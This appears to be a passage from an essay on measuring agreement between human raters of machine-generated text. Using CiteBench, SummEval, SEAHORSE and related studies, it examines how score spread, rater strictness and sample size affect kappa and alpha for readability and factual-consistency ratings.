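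Even that fifth may include habits that the raters share, such as rewarding longer outputs, because these add to the covariance too.

### When the outputs are much alike

Suppose two raters both give a 5 to 90 of 100 outputs. On the other ten, one rater gives a 5 and the other a 4, and each gives the 4 five times. They agree exactly on 90% of the outputs and never differ by more than one point, but kappa is −0.05. Each rater's scores have a variance of only 0.0475, so the disagreement expected by chance is 0.095, slightly less than the observed 0.10.

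Now suppose the 90 shared scores are spread evenly over the five levels, 18 at each, and the other ten outputs are unchanged. Exact agreement is still 90% and observed disagreement is still 0.10, but expected disagreement is now about 4.1, and kappa is 0.98.

The raters disagree just as much in both cases, but we have more evidence in the second case that they can tell good outputs from bad ones. In the first case neither rater found a clearly bad output, so we can't know whether they would have agreed about one.

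The table below shows the same effect in less extreme cases. In every row, the two raters have equal average scores and a root-mean-square difference of one point. The root-mean-square difference is the square root of the observed disagreement, and it gives large differences more weight than a plain average would.

| Standard deviation of each rater's scores | Kappa if the raters typically differ by one point |
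|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.78 |
| 1.19 | 0.65 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.84 | 0.29 |
| 0.71 | 0.01 |

In CiteBench, the standard deviation is 1.19 for readability scores and 0.84 for consistency scores. If the differences between raters' scores were the same size for both, kappa would be 0.65 for readability but 0.29 for consistency.

### An example from news summaries

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues compared ways of collecting human ratings in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) and found a similar effect in real data. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether machine-written summaries agreed with the original news articles. The same four systems summarised 100 articles from each of two datasets, and three workers judged each summary.

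In one dataset, CNN/DailyMail, the summaries usually have about three sentences, and the systems made relatively few factual errors. Many scores were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and the four systems' averages ranged only from 3.86 to 4.02. In the other dataset, XSum, a single sentence has to summarise the entire article, which often leads systems to get facts wrong. The scores there were more spread out, and the systems' averages ranged from 2.79 to 3.43.

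Tang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which depends on the spread of the scores in much the same way as kappa.

| Method | Alpha, CNN/DailyMail | Alpha, XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Ten-point ratings | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Choosing the best and worst of four summaries | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| The same, plus a score for how far apart they are | 0.29 | 0.31 |

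With five-point ratings, alpha was about five times as high on XSum as on CNN/DailyMail, even though exact agreement was slightly worse. At least two of the three workers gave different scores to 92% of the XSum summaries, compared with 88% of the CNN/DailyMail ones. This is hard to explain unless the wider spread of scores on XSum raised alpha.

Spread was probably not the only cause of the low alpha. Tang and colleagues also measured how much the workers' score ranges overlapped. The overlap averaged 0.88 on XSum but only 0.67 on CNN/DailyMail, where workers were more likely to use different parts of the scale. Some of the low alpha may therefore reflect differences in strictness.

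Ten-point scales improved alpha on both datasets, although workers gave the same summary different scores even more often, about 96% of the time. Tang and colleagues suggest that a finer scale can capture smaller differences, and observed that scores moved towards the extremes.

Choosing the best and worst summary helped most where the summaries were similar. This makes sense because each rater has to name one best and one worst summary for each article, so nobody can give all four a 5 and the spread of the judgments is fixed in advance. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the best summary is accurate.

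Workers could also sometimes compare systems reliably even when alpha for single summaries was low. The researchers split the ratings into two independent groups and correlated the systems' results from one group with those from the other. For five-point ratings, the correlation was 0.93 on XSum, even though alpha was only 0.22, because averaging over 100 summaries removes much of the random error. On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation was 0.46. Each correlation used only four systems, so these figures are rough.

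In another test, 43 workers repeated 860 of their ratings a week later, without knowing in advance that they would be asked to. On the five-point scale, a worker's score for the same summary changed by an average of 0.92 points. Each worker presumably had the same idea of factual consistency both times, so a good part of the disagreement between two people may have nothing to do with different ideas of it.

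### The CiteBench differences in points

Kappa and the standard deviations together give an estimate of how many points apart the CiteBench raters' scores were. Funkquist and colleagues published standard deviations for all 150 outputs but not for each rater in the rescored sample, so the estimate requires assuming that 1.19 and 0.84 apply to each rater there. Another assumption, for now, is that the raters in each pair had equal averages.

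Expected disagreement for readability is then 2 × 1.19² = 2.83. A kappa of 0.48 for A and C means that observed disagreement was 52% of this, or 1.47, and the square root of 1.47 is 1.21 points. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Raters and quality | Kappa | Typical difference | Typical difference if scores were paired at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C, readability | 0.48 | 1.21 | 1.68 |
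| A and C, consistency | 0.18 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| B and C, readability | 0.52 | 1.17 | 1.68 |
| B and C, consistency | 0.42 | 0.90 | 1.19 |

On these assumptions, both pairs were slightly closer together on consistency than on readability, even though kappa was lower for consistency. If they had differed by as many points on consistency as they did on readability, kappa for consistency would have been about −0.04 for A and C and 0.04 for B and C. If the readability scores had kept their wide spread but the raters had differed by as little as they did on consistency, kappa for readability would have been 0.59 for A and C and 0.71 for B and C.

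These differences are not small. The typical gap, a root-mean-square of 1.08 points, is slightly larger than the average change when Tang and colleagues' workers rated the same summaries again. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a root-mean-square is usually higher than a plain average.

The result for A and C is also fragile. If the consistency scores in their 25 outputs had a standard deviation of 0.95 instead of 0.84, their typical difference would be the same on consistency as on readability, and a larger standard deviation would reverse the order. A sample of 25 could easily differ that much from the full set. For B and C, the standard deviation would have to reach about 1.08 to make the two differences equal, which is less likely.

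A more basic objection is that scores near the bottom of a scale cannot differ much. Consistency averaged 2.04 on a scale that starts at 1, and if nearly every score is between 1 and 3, two raters will rarely be more than two points apart. As the last column of the table shows, two people who scored consistency without reading the texts, but used the levels in the usual proportions, would typically differ by 1.19 points. A and C, who had read the texts, differed by slightly more on readability, at 1.21 points.

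Compared with random pairing, the scores from raters A and C were 28% closer on readability but only 9% closer on consistency, so the smaller differences on consistency don't show that the raters were better at judging it. This is a good reason to use a measure like kappa, which accounts for chance agreement.

But the objection doesn't show that consistency is less intuitive, because the narrow spread could have two causes. The outputs may have been alike. None of the three systems could reliably guess what a human author had chosen to write about someone else's paper, and most outputs may have deserved a 2. In that case the raters had little to tell apart, and they might have agreed well on more varied texts. Alternatively, the outputs may have varied a good deal while the scale put most of them on the same level, since a 2 covers every output that is on topic but misses all the key aspects,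 whether the rest is accurate or nonsense. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by having the same raters score some deliberately good and bad citation texts along with the systems' outputs.

### When one rater is stricter

A difference between the raters' averages adds its square to the denominator of kappa and leaves the numerator alone. If both raters have the same standard deviation *s*, a strictness gap of *g* points multiplies kappa by 2*s*² / (2*s*² + *g*²). The same gap therefore does more damage when the scores vary less:

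| Strictness gap | Kappa multiplied by, if *s* = 0.84 | Kappa multiplied by, if *s* = 1.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

Two careful raters could easily differ by half a point in their average scores, and this lowers quadratic-weighted kappa only a little. In an example from De Raadt and colleagues, two observers rated a teacher on 35 items of a classroom checklist, with four levels from "predominantly weak" to "predominantly strong". One observer's average, calculated from the published table, was about 0.23 points higher. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.77, while an intraclass correlation that ignores such gaps was 0.81 and the ordinary correlation was 0.83.

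de Raadt and colleagues found that the three coefficients usually lead to similar conclusions, and that the differences between them are generally small if the raters have similar averages and variances. But this is no comfort when one rater is known to be stricter, as rater C was compared with rater A.

Strictness probably explains part of why A and C agreed so much less about consistency than B and C did, but not all of it. For strictness alone to lower kappa from 0.42 to 0.18, with the same correlation and spread, C would have to average about 1.4 points lower than A. If their averages were centred on the overall average of 2.04, A would average about 2.7 and C about 1.3, so C would have given most of the outputs the lowest score. Funkquist and colleagues write only that C "tends to be stricter", which doesn't sound like a difference of that size.

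A strict rater can also lower kappa by merging score levels. If C gave a 1 to every output that A scored 1 or 2, C's scores would vary less and would no longer distinguish between those two groups. The multipliers in the table above don't include this effect because they account only for changes in the averages.

A gap in strictness between A and C also raises the expected disagreement on consistency above what the calculation assumed, so the same kappa of 0.18 means a larger typical difference in points. If the gap was more than about 0.6 points for consistency and there was none for readability, then A and C were further apart on consistency than on readability after all. This threshold is slightly uncertain because the published standard deviation pools scores from all three raters and so already includes some of their differences in strictness.

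Researchers who publish kappa could easily report each rater's average score as well. Comparing the two averages for each pair of raters would show how much of their disagreement was a constant difference in strictness.

### What 25 outputs can show

Each kappa in CiteBench comes from 25 outputs, and another 25 would have given a different value. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the agreement that the same raters would reach over many more outputs of the same kind. Intervals calculated this way include the true value about 95% of the time.

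Vanbelle and colleagues recommend intervals based on Fisher's *z*-transformation for weighted kappa. Their full method needs the complete table of scores, which Funkquist and colleagues did not publish, but treating kappa as an ordinary correlation gives a rough answer:

1. Convert kappa to *z* = ½ ln((1 + κ)/(1 − κ)). For 0.18 this gives 0.182.
2. Calculate the standard error, 1/√(*n* − 3). For 25 outputs it is 1/√22, or 0.213.
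3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, which gives −0.236 and 0.600.
4. Convert both ends back to the scale of kappa, which gives −0.23 and 0.54.

| Kappa from 25 outputs | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.18 (consistency, A and C) | −0.23 to 0.54 |
| 0.42 (consistency, B and C) | 0.03 to 0.70 |
| 0.50 (readability, approximate) | 0.13 to 0.75 |

These intervals are so wide that we can conclude very little from the figures. For A and C, true agreement on consistency could be worse than chance or better than the observed agreement on readability.

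Overlapping intervals don't prove that two values are the same, so it is better to test the difference directly. On the *z* scale, 0.18 and 0.42 differ by 0.27, with a standard error of 0.30. If both pairs of raters really agreed equally well, a difference at least this large would appear in more than a third of studies of this size.

The evidence for a difference in kappa between readability and consistency is not much stronger. Averaged over both pairs of raters, the difference is about 1.1 standard errors if we treat the scores for the two qualities as independent. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about a quarter of studies. By the same rough method, a study would need two raters to score about 275 outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between kappas of 0.50 and 0.30 (the average of the two consistency figures).

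Rating more outputs would not show how other people would rate them. C took part in every comparison, so an unusual view of consistency on C's part would affect both consistency figures. To generalise, a study needs more raters as well as more outputs. Vanbelle and colleagues simulated a study with a three-level scale and an expected kappa of 0.75, aiming for an interval no wider than 0.20. With five raters and 40 recordings, 95% of the simulated datasets met this target. They chose six raters and 60 recordings to allow for dropouts.

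In a more recent example with an even smaller sample, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated how ready 20 ways of governing AI systems were for use, on a scale from 1 (deployable now) to 4 (speculative). A second person independently rated seven of them. The two raters agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two, which gave a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.74. Ansari notes that one more agreement would have raised it to 0.87. The rough interval for kappa with seven items runs from −0.03 to 0.96.

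The spread of scores also matters in Ansari's sample of seven items. Ansari gave five of them a 1, and the published kappa values (0.53 unweighted, 0.63 linear and 0.74 quadratic) fit only if both raters gave one of the remaining items a 2 and the other a 3. Without the item that both rated 3, quadratic-weighted kappa would be 0.33. Including that one item in the random sample therefore raised agreement from "fair" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. Ansari sensibly reports raw agreement alongside kappa and warns against reading much into the kappa value.

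### Two meanings of "harder to rate"

The claim that consistency is harder to rate than readability can mean that raters differ by more points when they score it, or that their scores tell the outputs apart less well. Vanbelle and colleagues call closeness in points "agreement" and the ability to tell outputs apart "reliability", and they complain that researchers often use the two words interchangeably. One can easily be high while the other is low. The raters who gave almost everything a 5 were very close in points, but their scores were no use for telling outputs apart.

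Kappa can rise even as squared errors grow. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, studied models trained to predict human ratings, such as programs that grade essays. They proved that the linear model with the highest kappa makes the same predictions as the one with the smallest squared errors, but stretched until they vary as much as the human scores do.

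For example, suppose the human scores have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the program's predictions. The predictions with the smallest average squared error have a variance of 0.25, an average squared error of 0.75 and a kappa of 0.40. Stretching them to a variance of 1 leaves the correlation unchanged and raises kappa to 0.50, but it also raises the average squared error to 1.00.

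In CiteBench, outputs were harder to tell apart on consistency than on readability, at least for raters A and C, although the sample is too small to be confident even of that. In points, the raters' scores were probably about as close on consistency as on readability, or slightly closer, unless A and C differed greatly in strictness. When CiteBench calls consistency "a less intuitive notion", it seems to mean instead that the raters were less sure what to look for. Kappa can't measure this directly, and very similar outputs could produce the same figures even if the raters knew exactly what to look for.

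Which meaning matters depends on what the scores are for. Researchers who apply a fixed cut-off need raters who are close in points. Those who check an automatic judge need scores that separate good outputs from bad ones, and scores that are all 2 can't do this. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest reporting at least one measure of each kind, along with how often raters used each level. For a five-point scale, this could be the average difference in points, kappa, and a count of the scores at each level.

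## What a rater must do to judge readability and factual consistency

A rater needs only the output and an ordinary command of the language to judge readability. Judging factual consistency also requires something to compare the output with, and a series of decisions that two careful people could make differently. This is probably the best reason to believe that consistency is less intuitive to judge, as CiteBench suggested. One reason to doubt it is that raters who disagree about a fact can often check the source text to find out who was right, but they have no such reference when they disagree about whether a sentence is awkward.

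### What counts as readable

"Readability" can refer to at least four things:

- Grammar is whether each sentence follows the rules of the language.
- Fluency is whether it also sounds natural. "The results of the test were of a positive kind" is grammatical but clumsy.
- Coherence is whether the sentences fit together, so that a reader can follow the order of ideas and tell whom each "he" or "she" refers to.
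- Ease of understanding is whether a particular reader can follow the text, which depends on its vocabulary and on what the reader already knows.

Common definitions cover different parts of this list. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had people score machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. They defined fluency as the quality of individual sentences, which should have no formatting problems or obvious grammatical mistakes, and coherence as the quality of all the sentences together. In *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of about 37,000 chatbot responses and defined coherence much more broadly, as being clear, easy to follow, consistent in style, and free of repetition and self-contradiction. They put difficult vocabulary on a separate scale called complexity, so a response full of legal terms can still get top marks for coherence.

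| | Fluency, Fabbri and colleagues | Coherence, Fabbri and colleagues | Coherence, Wang and colleagues | Readability, Funkquist and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Yes | No | Not named | Yes |
| Natural phrasing | Not named | No | Partly | Yes |
| Connections between sentences | No | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Difficult vocabulary | No | No | No, it has its own scale | Not named |

The same term can require raters to read different material. *OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) points out that "coherence" in dialogue means how well a reply fits the conversation so far, while in summarisation it means how well the summary holds together. A rater therefore has to read the conversation to judge coherence in dialogue.

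For most meanings of readability, though, a rater needs to read only the output. *MeanSum* (2018), a paper on a system that summarises customer reviews, reports two separate rating experiments. Raters who judged a summary's content saw the eight original reviews next to it, but raters who judged its language did not.

Readability can be hard to judge even though the rater needs only the output. One summary in Fabbri and colleagues' study was about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. It began with the tourist who filmed the accident and continued "he lost his footing", as if the tourist had fallen. Three experts gave it an average of 4.7 out of 5 for fluency but 2.7 for coherence. A rater with a single readability scale would have to decide whether fluency or coherence mattered more.

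The experts also gave this summary 2.0 for consistency. The same pronoun may be part of the reason, because a reader who takes it literally will believe something false about the tourist. One rater could reasonably treat such a fault as bad writing and another as a factual error.

Specialist prose is difficult in a different way. "We marginalise over latent alignments" is a good sentence to a statistician but means nothing to most people. A rater who judges fluency should give it a 5, and a layperson who judges ease of understanding might give it a 1. The three CiteBench raters had a background in the field, so they probably agreed about most technical terms. Their scores measure how readable the outputs were for readers with that background.

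Raters also differ in how much a mistake bothers them. For *Some Grammatical Errors are Frequent, Others are Important* (2022), researchers asked crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) how much the English mistakes in a text annoyed them. The researchers observe that people may judge a sentence harshly in academic writing but not in an email, and they cite earlier work in which readers wrongly judged impolite messages to be ungrammatical. Whether a rater calls a fault "minor" or "major" therefore depends partly on the rater's taste and the text's setting.

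### Three standards for factual consistency

Suppose the source text is a magazine article that gives the height of Mount Everest and wrongly dates the first ascent to 1954 instead of 1953. The reference text, a summary written by a person, gives only the height. A system then writes, "Climbers first reached the summit of Everest in 1954." This sentence agrees with the source text but is false. It also has none of the reference text's content, so a rater using the CiteBench scale would give it a low score. Changing the year to 1953 would make the sentence true, but it would then contradict the source text.

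A rater who compares an output with a reference text often has to check whether anything is missing, as well as whether the output's statements are right. Under the source and world standards, the rater normally checks only whether the statements are right, so one accurate sentence can pass. Fabbri and colleagues scored the choice of important content separately, as "relevance".

Even a human-written reference text can be inconsistent with its source. In the same study, the reference summaries averaged 4.47 for consistency with the news articles, while summaries made by copying the first three sentences of each article scored 4.98. Many references contained links and teasers for other stories. A system that reproduced one of these references word for word would not be fully consistent with the source article.

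Judging a summary against its source also gives different results from judging it against real-world facts. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), judges found that 26.9% of one system's summaries contained only information supported by the source document. Another 7.8% added unsupported information that was true. A rater who judges strictly by the source would reject this second group, even though the added information is accurate.

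Most unsupported additions, however, are false, including over 90% of those from the same system. *Know Your Audience* (2024) sorted the 17 faults it found in machine-written plain-language summaries of science into three true statements that the original text did not contain, nine false additions, and five reversals of a finding's direction. Under the source standard, all 17 would be errors. Under the world standard, probably only the three true statements would be excused.

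The difference matters more when people write the text. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used four automatic methods to check claims against outside sources, and human-written summaries scored higher than those from language models by an average of 0.04 to 0.13. Earlier studies had reported that the models' summaries were more factually consistent. According to the paper, people more often add background on purpose, while models more often make things up, so a check against the source text alone penalises people more. The choice of standard can therefore change which writer seems more accurate.

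Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, avoided this ambiguity by asking crowd workers separately whether a chatbot's response misrepresented the user's request and whether it was factually wrong "regardless of what the request said". For the second question, workers could consult Wikipedia or Google, so the text to compare with was potentially everything on the web rather than a page or two.

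### From a text to a single score

Once the standard is clear, a rater still has to decide what score to give a text. Suppose a source text reads, "Of 120 adults who took the drug for eight weeks, 70 had lower blood pressure at the end. Three stopped early because of dizziness." The generated text reads, "A trial of 120 patients found the drug safe and effective against high blood pressure."

| Step | How two careful raters could differ |
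|---|---|
| Split the output into claims | One finds two claims, that the drug is safe and that it is effective. The other also counts the trial, the number of patients and their condition, which makes five. |
| Find the relevant passage | One overlooks the dizziness, which could be pages away in a full report. |
| Decide whether it supports the claim | One accepts 70 improvements out of 120 as "effective". The other wants a comparison with people who did not take the drug. |
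| Decide which inferences to allow | The source text never states that the adults had high blood pressure. One assumes it, and the other does not. |
| Weigh the errors | One thinks "safe" is a mild overstatement. The other thinks it is the most dangerous word in the sentence. |
| Reduce everything to one number | One gives a 4 because most claims are right. The other gives a 2 because of a single serious error. |

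The number of claims a rater finds in the output can affect the score. If "safe" is the only unsupported claim, it is half of the claims for a rater who found two and a fifth for a rater who found five. The two raters could therefore give different scores even if they agree completely about the facts.

Raters can differ considerably even before they turn the errors they find into an overall score. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), a study of hospital records, two medical experts marked the unsupported passages in 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients. They agreed on an average of 1.55 out of 2.86 passages per summary. In 100 machine-written summaries, they agreed on an average of 0.67 out of 1.14. The experts did not have to give an overall score, so their differences must have come from finding the passages, judging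 them, or deciding where one ended and what kind of error it was.

The work was also slow. Each expert spent 30 hours on the doctors' summaries, about 18 minutes per summary, and another six hours reaching agreement. Rating a short text for readability, by contrast, takes little longer than reading it.

Researchers can write rules about which inferences to accept, but raters still need judgment to apply them. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) instructed two professional proofreaders to mark new information as inconsistent unless it was common knowledge or a logical inference. This rule sensibly allows a summary to mention that Paris is in France, but it doesn't settle whether common knowledge includes the usual dose of aspirin, or whether a man who "missed his train" arrived late.

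The severity of an error is no easier to define. *Style Over Substance* (2023) planted errors in answers to test how people and language models judged them. It mainly counted invented names and wrong numbers as minor, and incorrect facts and suggestions as major. This is reasonable for everyday questions, but in a scientific citation the number may be the entire finding, and most researchers would consider a wrong one major.

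The last step can also combine largely unrelated qualities. Wang and colleagues gave their raters a worked example in which a chatbot had to summarise a passage about blue light in two sentences. One response copied the first sentence of the passage. It was accurate but got 1 out of 4 for correctness, because their definition of correctness also requires a response to cover everything the user asked for. A rater who took "correctness" in its ordinary sense might well have given it a 4.

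Raters also have trouble reducing a text's readability to a number, and they don't always give the same number twice. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item when asked again after a short time. Ratings near the ends of the scale tend to be more stable than those in the middle. This may have helped the CiteBench raters judge readability, since many outputs were close to perfect.

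### When readers infer different things

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether people disagree about inferences simply because they are careless, in which case more raters or better pay would solve the problem. They took 100 pairs of short sentences from each of five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 people. Each person assumed that the first sentence was true and moved a slider to indicate how likely the second was. After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgments each.

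If the disagreement were only noise, the judgments for a pair should scatter around one value. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten judgments per pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten judgments. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of them a sizeable second group of people understood the sentences differently, and this division also appeared in the judgments that had been set aside.

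These disagreements were often about the meaning of ordinary words. People were divided over whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully, and over whether someone who "confessed that" something happened must have been telling the truth. Neither side was being careless. A rater would face the first question when deciding whether an output could replace "swatted" with "hit hard."

More context did not reduce disagreement. In a second experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people pairs with three levels of context: two single words, two sentences that differed only in those words, and a paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the judgments rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, most people thought that boating neither implied nor ruled out picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some still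 thought so, but a larger group decided the text ruled out picnicking.

Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which could explain some of the increase in variance. Fatigue explains the division into separate groups less convincingly, since tired people should make scattered mistakes. That division became clearer from words to sentences but hardly changed from sentences to paragraphs.

The 20% figure shouldn't be applied directly to generated text. The researchers chose the pairs to cover many kinds of inference, while a typical summary probably contains many claims that nobody would dispute. They also deliberately gave people very light instructions, and a stricter rule might have led the two groups to agree. Researchers have long disagreed about whether to impose such a rule. In 2005 Zaenen and colleagues wanted a precise definition of how much world knowledge a reader may use. Manning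 replied in 2006 that the task should stay natural for untrained people. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski side with Manning because they want computers to learn what people actually infer. Anyone who wants two raters to give the same score has more reason to side with Zaenen.

### Errors that raters miss

Raters can also miss errors, especially in fluent writing. Elangovan and colleagues review psychology experiments in which people tended to believe statements that were easy to process, either because of their presentation or because they were familiar. They connect this with the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences how each quality is judged. A rater who enjoys reading a text may therefore give it a higher score for accuracy without checking it properly.

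To test part of this idea directly, Hosking and colleagues told language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers, who did not see these instructions, marked whether each response contained a factual error or misrepresented the request. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

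| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowd workers | Factual errors, authors | Request misrepresented, crowd workers | Request misrepresented, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the authors found the most. This is strong evidence that a confident tone affects judgments of fact, but weaker evidence of how many errors the workers missed, because the authors checked only a subset of the responses and knew what they were testing. The authors call their own ratings a useful estimate that is "not strictly" unbiased.

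Relevance, like tone, influenced the workers' judgments of facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response to a completely different request. This mismatch does not make the response's statements less true, and the instructions told workers to judge facts independently of the request, but they still marked more factual errors in these responses. Fabbri and colleagues saw a similar confusion with a summary that contained the words "camera camera camera". Experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, but crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2, as if the repetition made it less accurate.

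People who know the subject miss errors too. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 participants compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers, and overlooked incorrect information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. They usually preferred the human answers, but 77% of the ChatGPT answers they did prefer were wrong. The researchers attribute this to ChatGPT's thorough and well-phrased writing.

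Raters are especially likely to miss errors in citation text because the errors can be subtle. *Factored Verification* (2023) used language models to check summaries of academic papers against the abstracts of the papers they cited. The researchers say they would probably have missed many of the errors without GPT-4's comments, and they expected non-experts to miss them too.

Missed errors don't always lower agreement. Suppose an output contains one false statement, and two raters each have an independent chance *p* of noticing it. The chance that exactly one notices it is 2*p*(1 − *p*).

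| Chance that each rater notices | Both notice | Only one notices | Neither notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 60% | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 20% | 4% | 32% | 64% |

Two raters who each notice 20% of errors disagree less often about an output that contains an error than two who each notice 60%, because they usually both miss it. If they learned to check more carefully, their agreement might get worse before it got better, even though their ratings would be more valid.

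### Trying out the CiteBench scales

The CiteBench raters had an easier task in one respect, because they compared each output with a reference text short enough that they rarely had to search for the relevant passage. It was harder to decide which level of the scale described what they had found.

The following reference text is invented: "Lee trained a parser on German news text and raised its accuracy by five points by adding word stems, but the parser was slow and failed on social media posts." A parser is a program that works out the structure of sentences. For this example, the passage has four key points: the training text, the gain from word stems, the slowness and the failure on social media. A careful rater could defend the scores below from the wording of the consistency scale.

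| Output | What it does | Scores a rater could defend |
|---|---|---|
| "Lee trained a parser on German news text." | Covers one key point of four | 2 or 3 |
| "Lee trained a parser on German news text and raised its accuracy by five points by adding word stems." | Covers half the key points correctly | 3 |
| The same, followed by "The parser was slow but worked well on social media posts." | Covers all four points but contradicts one | 3 or 4 |
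| "Lee found that the simplest way of storing German grammar rules used the least memory." | Is true of Lee's paper but differs from the reference text | 2, perhaps 1 |
| "Lee proved that German parsers need no training text." | Is on the same topic but false | 2 |
| The whole reference text, followed by "Lee's parser won a national prize", which is untrue | Covers everything and adds a falsehood | 3, 4 or 5 |

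The scale mixes topic, coverage and accuracy. Topic separates level 1 from level 2, and the higher levels mostly measure coverage. Accuracy appears explicitly only at level 3, where misrepresenting a few key details counts the same as omitting them. So an output that covers half the points without mistakes gets a 3, and one that gets a key point backwards may also get a 3.

Some outputs fall between the levels. A 2 requires an output to miss all the key aspects, and a 3 allows it to miss only a few, so an output that captures one point out of ten fits neither. This gap is especially a problem because consistency averaged 2.04, so many outputs must have been close to it. The lack of a level for added falsehoods may have mattered less, since few outputs came near to covering everything.

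The wording also leaves raters to decide what separates a "key aspect" from a "factual detail". If one rater thinks the slowness of Lee's parser is a key aspect and another thinks it is a detail, an output that omits only the slowness gets a 3 from the first and a 4 from the second. A single-sentence reference may have just one key aspect, and a rater could give an output that gets it wrong a 3 for misrepresenting a key aspect or a 2 for missing the only one.

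Funkquist and colleagues searched their data for phrases such as "in this paper" and found that about 15% of the reference texts in Chen Delve, one of the two datasets in the human evaluation, referred to the citing paper. Levels 2 to 4 of the scale concern facts "about the cited papers", but a 5 requires the same message and detail as the original text. A rater could fairly ignore the part about the citing paper or count it as missing from the generated text.

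The readability scale has gaps too, but they are smaller. A 4 allows one or two minor problems and a 3 is for texts with some major ones, so a text with three minor problems fits neither level. Length makes this worse, because three slips are hardly noticeable in one of the long Chen Delve paragraphs but would annoy most readers in a single sentence. The scale also doesn't mention unclear pronouns, so one rater might call the summary about the palace guard perfectly readable while another finds a major fluency problem.

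Raters also had to decide how to treat odd symbols. The benchmark replaces the names of cited papers with numbers in brackets, and one of the two datasets uses the code "#OTHEREFR" for papers outside the input. A system trained on this data could easily copy the code into its own sentences. Formatting problems count against fluency under Fabbri and colleagues' definition, but the CiteBench scale doesn't specify whether to penalize them.

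## Agreement on readability and consistency across studies

Of the studies that measured rater agreement on both factual consistency and readability, some found lower agreement on factual consistency, some found almost no difference, and some found lower agreement on readability. The gap in CiteBench is therefore not a general rule, although at least one other study found a similar one.

The fairest comparison is between two qualities within one study, where the same raters scored the same texts.

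### SEAHORSE and the effect of chance correction

The largest of these studies is *SEAHORSE* (2023), a Google collection of 96,645 rated summaries of news articles and how-to guides in six languages. People wrote some of the summaries, and eight models wrote the rest. The models ranged from small networks stopped early in training to PaLM, then one of the largest language models, so the raters saw both very good and very bad summaries.

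For each summary, a rater answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" to six questions. Before seeing the article, the rater judged whether the summary was comprehensible, free of unnecessary repetition and grammatically correct. After seeing the article, the rater judged whether all the information in the summary was attributable to it, whether the summary captured its main ideas, and whether the summary was concise. A "No" on comprehensibility, the first question, ended the rating.

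Raters could not see the article when they rated grammar, so a factual error could affect that rating only if they spotted it unaided. But a rater who had just noticed bad grammar could let it influence the attribution rating.

The raters were full-time, paid and trained for this task. The researchers prepared 109 summaries with known correct ratings, and each new rater tried 20 to 30 of them. Those who did badly received feedback and rated another 10 to 20, repeating this as necessary. Most summaries in the final collection got one rating, but a subset got two more so the researchers could measure agreement. The middle column below is calculated from the other two.

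| Question | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | 93% | 86% | 0.49 |
| Free of repetition | 97% | 77% | 0.87 |
| Grammatical | 89% | 83% | 0.35 |
| Attributable to the article | 73% | 49% | 0.47 |
| Captures the main ideas | 68% | 47% | 0.40 |
| Concise | 72% | 53% | 0.41 |

The raw figures seem to support CiteBench strongly. Two raters disagreed about attribution 27% of the time and about comprehensibility 7% of the time. Raw agreement was also lower on attribution than on comprehensibility and grammar in all six languages. The gap was narrowest in Spanish, where agreement was 74% on attribution and 83% on grammar.

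Alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, removes nearly all of this gap. For comprehensibility, an observed disagreement of 7% and an alpha of 0.49 imply an expected disagreement of 0.07 / (1 − 0.49), or about 14%. Raters could therefore have agreed 86% of the time by chance. This is plausible because a simple average over the nine sources of summaries gives 92% "Yes" answers for comprehensibility, and two raters who each say "Yes" at random 92% of the time will agree 85% of the time. For attribution, the average is 53%, so chance agreement is only about 50%.

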